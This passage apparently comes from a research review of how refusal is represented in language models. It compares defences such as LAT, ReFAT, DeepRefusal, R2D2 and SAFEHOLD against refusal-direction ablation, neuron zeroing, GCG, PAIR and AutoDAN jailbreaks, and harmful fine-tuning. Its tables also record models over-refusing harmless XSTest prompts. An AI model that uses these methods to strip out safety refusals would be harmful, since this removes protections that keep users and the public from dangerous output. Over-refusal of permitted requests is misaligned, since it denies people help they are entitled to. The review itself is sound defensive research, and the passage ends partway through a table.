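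A model may also have several refusal directions that each cover different kinds of requests. The 11 refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* fall into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for ill-posed tasks. Ablating a single safety direction in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models nearly eliminated refusals on two sets of harmful requests, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in CoCoNot's non-safety categories. The remaining directions were producing refusals for other kinds of requests, and they did not make up for the loss of the safety direction on harmful ones. Reblitz-Richardson did not find a single controlling direction in GPT-OSS-20B, but that doesn't prove redundancy either.

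### Latent adversarial training in Llama-2

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) is the study most often cited as evidence that refusal becomes concentrated. It compares Llama-2-7B-chat with two fine-tuned versions, one trained against perturbed embeddings and one trained with latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbed the residual stream at the fourth layer. The perturbations were meant only to raise the loss, not to produce a particular harmful reply, so these models differ from the ones Sheshadri and colleagues built.

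They recorded activations at the last prompt token in layer 14 for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and computed the SVD shares and a refusal direction for each model. They then ablated directions at every layer and position while the models responded to 520 harmful requests.

| Model | First component | Second component | Refusals, own direction ablated | Refusals, original model's direction ablated | Refusals, LAT model's direction ablated |
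|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT concentrates refusal and so makes the model more vulnerable to attacks that use its own refusal direction. The refusal rates only weakly support the claim about vulnerability. The LAT model's rate was 3.5 points lower than the original model's, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% for the LAT model and 16.9% to 23.9% for the original), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

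When attacked with its own refusal direction, the embedding-trained model still refuses 38.1% of requests, and the interval is well clear of the others. The LAT model's direction lowers that to 13.7%, so most of the apparent resistance came from the model's own direction being a weak attack. Under the most damaging direction tried on each model, the refusal rates are 10.8% for the original, 13.7% after embedding training and 16.9% after LAT, which now looks slightly the most resistant. On this evidence, refusal is not redundant in any of the three models, since each failed to refuse at least 83% of the requests.

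It is unclear why the LAT direction transfers so well. LAT may have produced a cleaner version of a mechanism that all three models share, which is roughly how Abbas and colleagues interpret it. The direction may also just be a better estimate. Each pair matches a harmful instruction with an unrelated harmless one, so every difference contains a lot of irrelevant variation in topic, and averaging over 100 pairs removes only some of it. After LAT, a larger part of each difference may be common to all pairs, which would make the average less noisy. If this second explanation is right, estimating the original model's own direction from a few thousand pairs would make it about as damaging as the LAT model's.

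The LAT model's larger second component is also ambiguous. The first two components together hold 74% of the variance after LAT, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training, which suggests concentration. But the LAT model's second component is more than a third the size of its first, compared with about a tenth in the other two models, which suggests that something has spread from one direction to two. The second component may not concern refusal at all, since the harmful and harmless instructions came from different collections, and Abbas and colleagues ablated only the difference in means, not the second component.

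If the shares are squared singular values, the stable ranks are about 1.9 after LAT, 2.0 in the original model and 2.3 after embedding training. Labunets links a higher stable rank to refusals that are harder to ablate. The results with each model's own direction follow that order, but those with the most damaging direction do not. Any concentration under LAT also isn't typical of robustness training, because Lan and colleagues found a nearly flat effective rank under R2D2.

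### Removing the refusal direction after ReFAT

Yu and colleagues extended the removal test to more kinds of robustness training. They ablated the refusal direction from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B while the models responded to 400 harmful requests, and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over three judges.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
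| Refusals only | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| R2D2 | 43.9% | 44.6% | Not tested |
| LAT | 45.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Embedding training | 36.5% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

The row for refusals only is a matched control, since it uses ReFAT's training data without the ablation. In Llama, nearly all of ReFAT's benefit came from the ablation, while in Gemma, ordinary refusal training alone produced about two-thirds of the benefit. The ReFAT version of Llama fulfilled 7.6% of requests with no attack, and removing the refusal direction raised that by less than 3 points. The increase was larger for the Mistral and Gemma versions, at about 15 and 14 points.

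ReFAT trains a model on almost exactly this test. Both the training and the test remove a refusal direction, although the training skips the step that restores the harmless average, to save computation. A good result could therefore reflect practice on this specific task and might not carry over to other disturbances.

I think the objection limits the result without cancelling it.

ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction every four steps, so a model can't satisfy the training objective simply by moving refusal to a new direction that the averages would pick up. It has to refuse without that direction, which is a limited form of redundancy. The 97.6% compliance rate on XSTest was measured without ablation, so it doesn't show whether the model still answers harmless requests under ablation.

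Results on prompt attacks that ReFAT never trained on give some evidence of wider benefit. In Llama, the attack success rate (ASR) of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attacks fell from 27.1% to 13.3%, and that of PAIR fell from 29.9% to 11.5%. Yu and colleagues also ran the reverse intervention on the untreated models. When they reset the refusal direction on successful attack prompts to its usual value for plain harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working, so suppressing this direction matters to real attacks. But LAT reduced the ASR of GCG further than ReFAT did, to 9.1%, while the LAT model's ASR under ablation of the refusal direction was still 45.0%, so a model can evidently resist GCG well and still depend heavily on one direction.

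Some of the GCG prompts that still beat ReFAT push the model to answer in another language, such as Italian, or in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues point out that these contexts are far from the harmless instructions they used to compute the refusal direction, and suggest using more varied instructions. The model may represent refusal differently in those contexts, so that training removed the wrong direction for them, or it may fail to recognise the harm. Yu and colleagues give examples but no failure rates, so it's hard to know how common the problem is.

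### Moving refusal or duplicating it

DeepRefusal, a later method, also trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, compute the direction once, from the original model, and then remove it at random places during training:

h' = h − Q M r̂r̂ᵀh

Q is 1 with probability p for each layer, M is 1 with probability p for each token position within that layer, and both are otherwise 0. Training removes the direction from an activation only when both are 1, which happens a quarter of the time at the preferred setting of p = 0.5. The training also starts some replies with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and rewards the model for refusing anyway.

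Xie and colleagues varied p and tested each resulting version of Llama-3-8B by ablating either the original model's refusal direction or a new one computed from the trained model.

| p | ASR, original direction ablated | ASR, own direction ablated | ASR, CodeAttack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
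| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 49.5% |

The p = 0 model is the matched control, trained on the same data and harmful openings but without ablation. At p = 0.3, refusal had mostly moved to a new direction and depended on it about as much as it had on the old one. Removing the original direction had little effect, but removing the new one still worked 73.5% of the time. Testing only the original direction would therefore have made refusal look redundant. The model withstood both ablations only from p = 0.5.

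CodeAttack had almost stopped working by p = 0.3. Moving refusal was apparently enough to defeat it, though the training may instead have changed something that neither ablation measures. The low ASRs at p = 0.7 and p = 1 are less impressive than they look, because those versions refused 40% to 50% of the harmless prompts in the over-refusal test.

Llama-2-7B shows the same difference at p = 0.5. After DeepRefusal, its ASR was 0.0% with the original direction ablated and 36.9% with the trained model's own direction ablated. Gemma-7B's ASR was low in both cases, at 1.3% and 0.0%. For Llama-3-8B, Xie and colleagues also constructed the direction in three other ways, two of them based on Wollschläger and colleagues' cones, and the ASR never exceeded 1.3%.

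DeepRefusal did better than ReFAT in other languages, as far as the two can be compared. It cut the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 20–29% to below 1% for harmful requests translated into Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. However, these were plain translations, while the prompts that defeated ReFAT were optimised attacks that changed the language of the reply.

The two studies report conflicting results for recomputing the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does. Yu and colleagues report that ablation succeeded against ReFAT-trained Llama-3-8B 10.4% of the time. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction while training the same base model, ablation succeeded 75.8% of the time, and they found the recomputed directions unstable. Their variant kept DeepRefusal's random ablation, so it did not fully replicate ReFAT. But the 10.4% still needs confirmation, because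 Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison after failing to reproduce its results reliably.

### Ten old directions and one new one

Coalson and Hong's method trains for redundancy most explicitly, and ablating all ten directions found during training barely affected their Llama-3-8B model. They also ran a test less like the training, in which they computed two new directions from each finished model, one by the difference in means and one by the gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues, and ablated each separately.

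| Training of Llama-3-8B | ASR, difference in means ablated | ASR, optimised direction ablated | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
| Embedding training | 0.0% | 13.5% | 18% |
| LAT | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Repeated ablation of all earlier directions | 0.0% | 17.0% | 92% |

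In the model trained by repeated ablation, an attack using one newly optimised direction weakened refusal more than an attack using all ten old directions. Refusal no longer depended on the old directions, but it still relied in part on something else that a single vector could capture. Most refusals survived even the new direction, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 17.0%, far below the original 93.0%.

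Embedding training and refusals after harmful openings gave similar ASRs without ablation in training. These two models answered only 18% and 26% of the harmless XSTest prompts (last column), so they may withstand ablation because they refuse nearly everything that sounds dangerous. The model trained by repeated ablation answered 92%. Training on other XSTest prompts helped it do so, but blanket refusal can't explain its ASR.

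On Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal looks much less redundant here than in Xie and colleagues' tests, scoring 16.0% instead of 0.2% when the difference-in-means direction is ablated. On Llama-2-7B the difference is reversed, with 1.0% here and 36.9% in their tests. LAT versions of Llama-3-8B have scored 45.0%, 51.5% and 91.0% under ablation in the three studies. The studies use different prompts, judges and ablation details, and in some cases different training runs. Rankings within a study are somewhat informative, but the absolute figures vary too much between studies to establish how redundant a given method makes a model.

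The ten directions also differed in activity. In the finished Llama-3-8B, the first five were more active on harmful prompts than on benign ones, while the last five were close to zero on every kind of prompt. AutoDAN and PAIR attacks cut the activity of the first two by 53% to 58% but that of the next three by only 25% to 45%, and GCG reduced all five by 10% to 15%. No attack eliminated activity in all five, which is what we would expect if refusal were redundant. But measuring activity doesn't establish that the less suppressed directions caused the refusals. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse by some nonlinear means that a search for directions can't find.

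They also tested individual neurons. They scored neurons by the size of their weights and inputs, selected those important for harmful prompts but not for benign ones, and set increasing numbers of them to zero. Three of the four original models reached an ASR of at least 85% with less than an 8% drop in general accuracy. The trained models generally lost about 19% of their accuracy before passing that ASR, and Llama-3-8B had reached an ASR of only 78% after losing nearly 25%. The test usefully tracks general accuracy as neurons are removed. The results fit redundancy, but they would also fit a model whose refusals had become entangled with its general abilities, so that removing one would harm the other.

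### SAFEHOLD and the missing removal test

SAFEHOLD addresses a different attack, in which a customer of a fine-tuning service submits harmful training examples. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, add two safety losses to every training step:

L = L_submitted + 0.6 L_anchor + L_refusal

SAFEHOLD's anchor loss keeps the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply close to the original model's on eight harmful prompts. Its refusal loss trains the model to produce every token of a fixed refusal to those prompts. Protecting both the start of a refusal and its continuation provides a kind of backup. Across five models and three benchmarks of harmful coding requests, the average attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 23.1% with SAFEHOLD and 95.1% without it.

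In their ablation study, Tian and colleagues removed parts of the loss. Average ASR was 71.9% with the anchor loss alone and 43.3% with the refusal loss alone, so both losses contribute during training. These results are not evidence that the finished model could lose a direction or a set of neurons and still refuse, because the study did not remove either from the defended models.

Tian and colleagues selected neurons that distinguished harmful from benign requests in the original models and found that harmful fine-tuning lowered the activity of 44% to 55% of them. Of these, 63% to 77% were more active with SAFEHOLD than without it, which they interpret as recovery. But if fine-tuning changed activity at random, it would lower the activity of roughly half of any set of neurons. Chance alone could also produce about as much recovery as they report, because if the two fine-tuned models had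 each drifted independently and equally around the original values, 75% of the neurons that became less active without SAFEHOLD would be more active with it.

The harmfulness direction is better evidence that SAFEHOLD preserves some of the model's internal structure. Harmful fine-tuning rotated this direction by 54.4 degrees on average from its original orientation, but by only 20.4 degrees with SAFEHOLD. This does not show that refusal became redundant. If changing a single direction could stop the original model from refusing, a defence that keeps the model's internals close to the original may well keep that weakness too.

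## How the refusal direction moves during adversarial training

Most results on concentration and redundancy come from finished models, but Lan and colleagues examined checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They trained Mistral-7B for 500 steps with R2D2, which keeps updating its GCG attack prompts as the model changes. They trained a second copy with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same conversations. Both runs started from the pretrained model, so R2D2 had to train it to refuse as well as to resist attacks.

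The study measured behaviour and internal geometry at steps 50, 100, 250 and 500, and at an earlier reference checkpoint. The reference was the first checkpoint that consistently refused a set of probe prompts, which was step 30 for R2D2 and step 5 for SFT.

### From refusing everything to partial vulnerability

The table shows the R2D2 model's behaviour and the layer of its best control direction, which the next part explains. Three annotators judged the answers to 60 harmless prompts without knowing which checkpoint had produced each answer.

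| Step | ASR, replayed GCG | ASR, adaptive GCG | ASR, adaptive AutoDAN | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered fully | Layer of control direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0% | 24 |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 23 |
| 100 | 0% | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | Not tested | 24 |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 15.0% | 0 |
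| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 0 |

The early checkpoints resisted every attack because they refused everything. The model probably learned to refuse everything before it had been trained against a strong attack. At each training step, R2D2 updates 8 of its 180 attack prompts with five GCG steps each, so by step 50 the average prompt had received only about 11. Mazeika and colleagues had added ordinary conversation to R2D2 to prevent blanket refusal, but in this run the conversation data took more than 100 steps to visibly affect XSTest refusals. One likely reason is that a single fixed refusal sentence is much easier to learn than varied conversation.

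As the model began to answer harmless prompts again, attacks also began to succeed. The replayed attacks showed little of this change. At step 250 they succeeded 3.5% of the time, while new GCG attacks built against that checkpoint succeeded 41.5% of the time. The checkpoint was also still over-cautious, refusing two-thirds of the safe XSTest prompts.

Replayed attacks succeeded against the SFT model 50.5% to 64.0% of the time throughout. At step 500, adaptive GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 61.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% for replayed GCG against the SFT model. Lan and colleagues did not run adaptive attacks on the SFT model, so R2D2 may still have made attacks harder. But these figures are little evidence that the R2D2 model had learned a sharper boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

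This weakness may not apply to R2D2 in general. Mazeika and colleagues reported a GCG success rate of 5.9% after 500 steps on the same base model, with the same pool size and update schedule. Lan and colleagues gave the toward and away losses half as much weight, trained only low-rank corrections to the attention matrices, and used a single random seed. But the original R2D2 model also over-refused. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused harmless requests phrased as commands.

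### How the control direction is chosen

At each checkpoint, Lan and colleagues computed a difference of means between harmful and safe prompts for every candidate layer and each of the last five prompt positions. They then scored each candidate direction by two tests and a penalty:

S = S_refuse + S_comply − KL

For S_refuse, they added the direction to safe prompts and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting activations and the average harmful activation. For S_comply, they ablated the direction on harmful prompts and measured the similarity to the average safe activation. S_refuse and S_comply can each be at most 1.

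The KL term measures how much ablating the direction changes the model's predictions on safe prompts. If P is the normal distribution over next tokens and P′ the distribution after ablation, it is the average over safe prompts of

KL = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / P′(y))

Lan and colleagues discarded any direction with a KL divergence above 0.10. Without this limit, they might have chosen a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts but also carries information the model needs for ordinary answers. Ablating that direction would have changed refusals merely by damaging the model.

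Up to step 100, the best remaining direction was in layer 23 or 24 of 32. At steps 250 and 500, it was in layer 0, the first layer. Its total score fell from about 1.9 to 1.1, almost entirely because S_refuse dropped from about 0.97 to 0.20. Adding the chosen direction to safe prompts therefore no longer made them look like harmful ones, so it was a poor refusal direction by this test, even though it was the best candidate that met the rule.

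The layer also limits what the direction could represent. The candidate positions are at template tokens after the instruction, and the vectors for these tokens start out the same in every prompt. After one layer, harmful and safe prompts can differ there only by what one round of attention has collected, which is probably little more than the words in the request.

### Whether the jump is an effect of the selection rule

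Lan and colleagues describe the jump as a change in where the model controls refusal. They add that late-layer directions may still distinguish harmful from safe prompts and have become unusable only because of the KL limit. The limit could even explain the whole jump, because it is much easier to satisfy when a model refuses everything.

Suppose a model starts its reply to a safe prompt with a refusal 99.9% of the time, and ablating a direction lowers this to 99%. The odds of refusal fall about tenfold, but the KL is only 0.007, so the direction passes. If the model instead refuses 60% of the time, the same tenfold fall lowers refusal to about 13% and gives a KL of 0.61, far over the limit. A late-layer direction with a constant effect on refusal would therefore pass at the early checkpoints and fail at the later ones.

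The timing fits this explanation. The chosen direction jumped between step 100, when the R2D2 model refused every safe XSTest prompt, and step 250, when it refused 66.4%. In the SFT model, the best direction was already in an early layer at step 50, when the model refused only 6.4% of those prompts. The KL of the layer-24 direction at steps 250 and 500 would help test the explanation. If it was above 0.10 while the direction's other two scores stayed high, refusal control had not left the late layers.

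Lan and colleagues also fixed a separate set of candidate directions for each kind of training, so the two models' scores are not on a common scale. They excluded the last fifth of the layers from the search, which therefore could not have found a control direction there.

### Rank and rotation

Redundancy might appear as an increase in the number of directions involved. To look for this, Lan and colleagues stacked the candidate directions from all layers and positions into a matrix and computed its effective rank. If q_k is the share of the matrix's variance in component k,

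effective rank = exp(−Σ q_k log q_k)

This measure is 1 when all the variance lies in one component and n when it is spread evenly over n components. If three components hold 95.5%, 3% and 1.5% of the variance, the measure is about 1.24, which is close to what Lan and colleagues found throughout R2D2 training. They conclude that refusal did not expand into more dimensions.

This is weak evidence against redundancy, because every row of the matrix is an average over prompts. In model G of the previous section, half the harmful prompts were at (6, 2) and half at (2, 6), and either number was enough to cause a refusal. Their average is (4, 4), so a matrix of such averages would have rank 1 despite the two routes to refusal. The effective rank could also easily miss a backup mechanism because it barely responds to a large difference in refusal behavior. It stayed between about 1.23 and 1.27 across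 both models, although one refused every safe XSTest prompt for much of its training and the other refused few.

R2D2 trains on one fixed refusal sentence, so a low rank would be unsurprising in any case if Labunets is right that repeated refusal openings concentrate refusal. Running R2D2 with varied refusals would test this explanation.

Lan and colleagues also measured rotation using principal angles, which compare two subspaces. Two planes that share a line but tilt 43° apart, for example, have principal angles of 0° and 43°. If the columns of Q_ref and Q_t are the three leading directions at the reference checkpoint and at step t, the angles are

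θ_i = arccos σ_i(Q_refᵀ Q_t)

where σ_i is the i-th singular value. At step 500, the largest angle was 42.6° for R2D2 and 53.3° for SFT, the less robust model under the replayed attacks. A larger rotation therefore did not go with more robustness.

The size of the angles is hard to interpret. The leading component held at least 95% of the variance at every checkpoint, leaving at most 5% for the second and third directions. The largest angle may mostly reflect these two directions, which noise easily disturbs. The starting points also differ, because the SFT reference comes from step 5, when the model had hardly begun to change.

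### Removing a direction and getting more refusals

Surprisingly, removing the late checkpoints' control direction made the R2D2 model refuse more. Lan and colleagues subtracted the direction at its own layer, at every token position, while the model generated its reply. A stronger version, which removed the three leading directions at that layer, also increased refusal.

| Step | Removed from layer 0 | ASR, replayed GCG | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered at least partly |
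|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Nothing | 3.5% | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| 250 | One direction | 0.3% | 76.4% | 56.7% |
| 250 | Three directions | 0% | 98.8% | 25.0% |
| 500 | Nothing | 25.0% | 22.8% | 86.7% |
| 500 | One direction | 0.3% | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| 500 | Three directions | 0% | 96.8% | 38.3% |

Ablating a refusal direction normally has the opposite effect and makes the model refuse less. Arditi and colleagues found this when they removed their direction at every layer, rather than at only one. The layer-0 direction therefore does not produce refusals in the usual sense.

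Lan and colleagues conclude that a few directions causally control refusal and that this control is tied to the model's usefulness. Another explanation is that removing part of the signal in the first layer damages the model's representation of any request. R2D2 refused everything for its first 100 training steps, and it learned to answer prompts scrambled by GCG with one fixed sentence. The damage could make other requests resemble those scrambled prompts in later layers, which would lead the model to give the same sentence.

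Damage to the model is a good explanation for the results of removing three directions. The model refused nearly all the safe XSTest prompts and its helpfulness collapsed, but its refusals were coherent. The SFT model, which had no default refusal sentence, barely changed. At step 500, removing three directions lowered its ASR from 57.8% to 48.8% and raised its XSTest refusals only from 7.6% to 10.0%.

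The one-direction result at step 500 is harder to attribute to damage alone. The ASR fell from 25% to 0.3%, but the model still gave at least partly helpful answers to 71.7% of the harmless prompts. The attacks may exploit something that the direction carries. The replayed attacks may also have been fragile, since a GCG prompt depends on an exact sequence of tokens, and a small change in the first layer could spoil its effect without improving how the model responds to harmful requests.

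Lan and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by removing random directions of comparable size from layer 0 and by building new attacks against the altered model, but they did neither. The ASRs are multiples of 1/400 before removal and 1/320 after, which suggests that Lan and colleagues used fewer attack prompts after removal. This can't explain the drop at step 500, because even if all 80 missing prompts had been successful attacks, the original ASR on the other 320 would have been about 6%.

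At step 50, when the control direction was still in layer 23, removing the three leading directions there had a different effect. XSTest refusals fell from 100% to zero, the ASR stayed at zero, and every answer to the 60 harmless prompts was empty or nonsensical. The model could no longer write its refusal, but it did not become able to answer. This need not conflict with the later results, because few layers remain after layer 23 to produce a coherent reply, compared with nearly all of them after layer 0.

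Setting the activations to zero along these directions may itself have caused the nonsense. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that the model Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 became incoherent under ordinary directional ablation but performed well under an affine version, which sets the amount along the direction relative to a reference point other than zero. Applying the same correction to the R2D2 model at step 50 would show whether it could write anything other than a refusal once the direction was removed.

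### Other models followed through training

Lan and colleagues' study appears to be the only one that tracks refusal geometry through adversarial training checkpoint by checkpoint. The closest comparison is Coalson and Hong's repeated ablation, which adds a new refusal direction in each round. Over seven rounds, the average success rate of four attacks on Gemma-2-2B fell from 54.8% to 1.2%, while the share of harmless requests the model answered stayed stable. A model can therefore become resistant to attack without first going through a period of blanket refusal. However, Coalson and Hong started with a model that already refused plain harmful requests, and they trained it to stay close to its original answers on harmless ones, so it had less to learn than Lan and colleagues' base model.

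Studies of ordinary fine-tuning give better evidence about rotation. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifted steadily during instruction tuning in three models, and that it drifted most in the early stages. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested whether such drift predicts safety. They fine-tuned instruction-following versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. Some runs mixed in 500 safety examples, 350 of them harmful requests.

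They trained the model on these examples in two ways. One used written replies that refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, and the other trained the model to reproduce the original model's predictions on the same text. The ASR is for harmful requests without a jailbreak. The last column gives the share of refusals that disappeared when they ablated the trained model's own direction.

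| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | ASR | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 4.8% | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 2.8% | −29% |
| Mistral, written replies | 0.718 | 1.0% | 28.0% | 19% |
| Mistral, original predictions | 0.976 | 46.7% | 7.9% | 32% |
| Mistral, both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 17.3% | 30% |
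| Llama, original | 1.000 | 5.8% | 4.8% | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 3.5% | 65% |
| Llama, written replies | 0.827 | 1.2% | 24.9% | 6% |
| Llama, original predictions | 0.995 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 71% |
| Llama, both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 10.5% | 54% |

In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and training with written replies rotated the direction by almost the same amount, about 43° and 44°, but one model fulfilled 69.6% of the harmful requests and the other 1.0%. A nearly unchanged direction was no better a guide to behaviour, since the attack success rate was 46.7% at a cosine of 0.976 and 7.1% at 0.960. This comparison is stronger than Lan and colleagues' because the models share a starting point and a measurement method. The difference in behaviour also held across three random seeds for one order of the tasks.

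The −29% for Mistral also reflects an increase in refusals after the direction was removed, but it gives little support to the much larger reversal under R2D2. Mistral refused only about 15% of harmful prompts to begin with, so the rise was roughly 4 percentage points, or two or three of the 60 test prompts.

Llama trained with written replies lost only 6% of its refusals under ablation. This might indicate redundancy, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always took the direction from layer 12 at the same token position. If training had changed the best layer or position for finding a refusal direction, they would have ablated the wrong direction. Lan and colleagues avoided this problem by searching again at every checkpoint, but this meant comparing directions from different layers or positions.

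A refusal direction's influence can also change while its orientation stays the same. Labunets estimated refusal directions at successive released stages of OLMo-2 1B. The directions stayed closely aligned from SFT onwards, but ablating them removed far fewer refusals at the SFT stage than at later ones. In separate fine-tuning runs, ablation had its largest effect within a narrow range of training steps. The R2D2 study used five checkpoints, so it could easily have missed such a range.

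Searches for refusal components can also give different results when the model has not changed. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of MLP neurons that could produce refusals on their own, at successive checkpoints of ordinary safety training in Llama-3-8B. When each search started from the previous result, the overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell gradually from 98% to 78%. Sets found by independent searches at a single checkpoint overlapped by only 26% on average. Lan and colleagues' search was more stable, since it picked out layer 23 or 24 at the first three R2D2 checkpoints and layer 0 at the last two. Repeating it with other prompts and training seeds would show how much of the jump to layer 0 comes from the training.

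## Whether training builds new refusal circuits

A refusal direction shows where the residual stream carries information about refusal, but not which attention heads and MLP blocks write it there. Training could rotate the direction while the same components write it, or build a new circuit that writes along the old direction. Coalson and Hong say that their repeated ablation teaches new refusal mechanisms, but they tested directions and neurons, and the same heads can write along several directions.

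### What would make a circuit new

Researchers describe a circuit as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge joins two nodes when one reads what the other has written to the residual stream. Training may produce a new refusal circuit by adding nodes that played no part in refusal before, or by changing the connections between existing nodes. For example, head A might feed MLP block B and head C feed block D before training. If A feeds D and C feeds B afterward, the circuit is new even though its components are the same. If training only strengthens the signal carried by the same nodes and edges, the model still has its old circuit.

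Experiments that test components one at a time can miss rewiring. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Pythia-1.4B on maths tasks it initially did badly on. At each checkpoint, they kept the highest-scoring 5% of edges as the circuit. Relative to their starting numbers, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes between checkpoints. Part of this gap may come from how the circuit is defined, because a node can stay in it as long as any of its edges does.

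Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning mainly added a few components, but Wang and colleagues point out that those models could already do their tasks before fine-tuning. Most robustness training also starts from a model that already refuses, so it may be closer to the earlier studies. The R2D2 run that Lan and colleagues followed started from a base model, so it is closer to the maths experiments.

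Repeated searches of the same model can return different lists of refusal neurons, as Yu, Huang and colleagues found, so a different list of components after training is only weak evidence of a new circuit. None of the studies below tests whether a component restores refusal under attack in a robustness-trained chat model but not in a matched control.

### Patching and its approximation

Let M be a number read from the model's output, such as how strongly it favours a refusal word over a compliant one. If a component has activation a on one prompt and a + δ on another, activation patching substitutes the second value for the first and measures

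Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Each component needs its own run. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks, so testing them all on 256 pairs of prompts takes about 270,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates every effect at once from the slope of M at a:

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass per pair, but it is accurate only if M is close to a straight line between the two activations. For example, if M(a) = a² − 3a and patching moves a from 1 to 4, M rises from −2 to 4, so the true effect is +6. The slope at a = 1 is −1, so the approximation gives −1 × 3 = −3, which would make a component that promotes refusal appear to suppress it.

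*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to curvature in the layers after the patched component. The paper's correction adds ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. In the example, this term is ½ × 3 × 2 × 3 = 9, which brings the estimate to the correct +6.

In real models, the correction helps more on some tasks than on others. For the five most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the average error of attribution patching was 20% to 53% of the range of true effects, depending on the task. Applying the correction in several small steps cut the error from 20% to 4% on a task that requires choosing the right name, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found a head that ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, so anyone using attribution patching to pick out that task's 20 heads would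 have missed it.

Some of these failures have been known for years. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak correlation between the two methods' scores (R² = 0.27). *AtP* (2024) describes one cause. When an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change has almost no effect, so the slope is close to zero even if replacing the whole activation would matter. The problem also varies by model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds no significant correlation between the methods in one robot-control model.

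### Three ways of teaching refusal

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the way a model learns to refuse affects the circuit it ends up with. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B using ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reasoning-augmented SFT and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). In reasoning-augmented SFT, the model learns to imitate replies that first explain why a request is safe or harmful. ORPO trains the model on pairs of replies, raising the odds of the better one relative to the worse.

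None of these methods is adversarial training, because none of them searches for attacks or perturbs the activations. The study can therefore show that the training method alters a refusal circuit, but not that robustness training does.

They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 from StrongREJECT, which presents harmful requests directly and under six kinds of attack. The last column shows over-refusal on XSTest.

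| Model | Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
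| Gemma-2-9B | Reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
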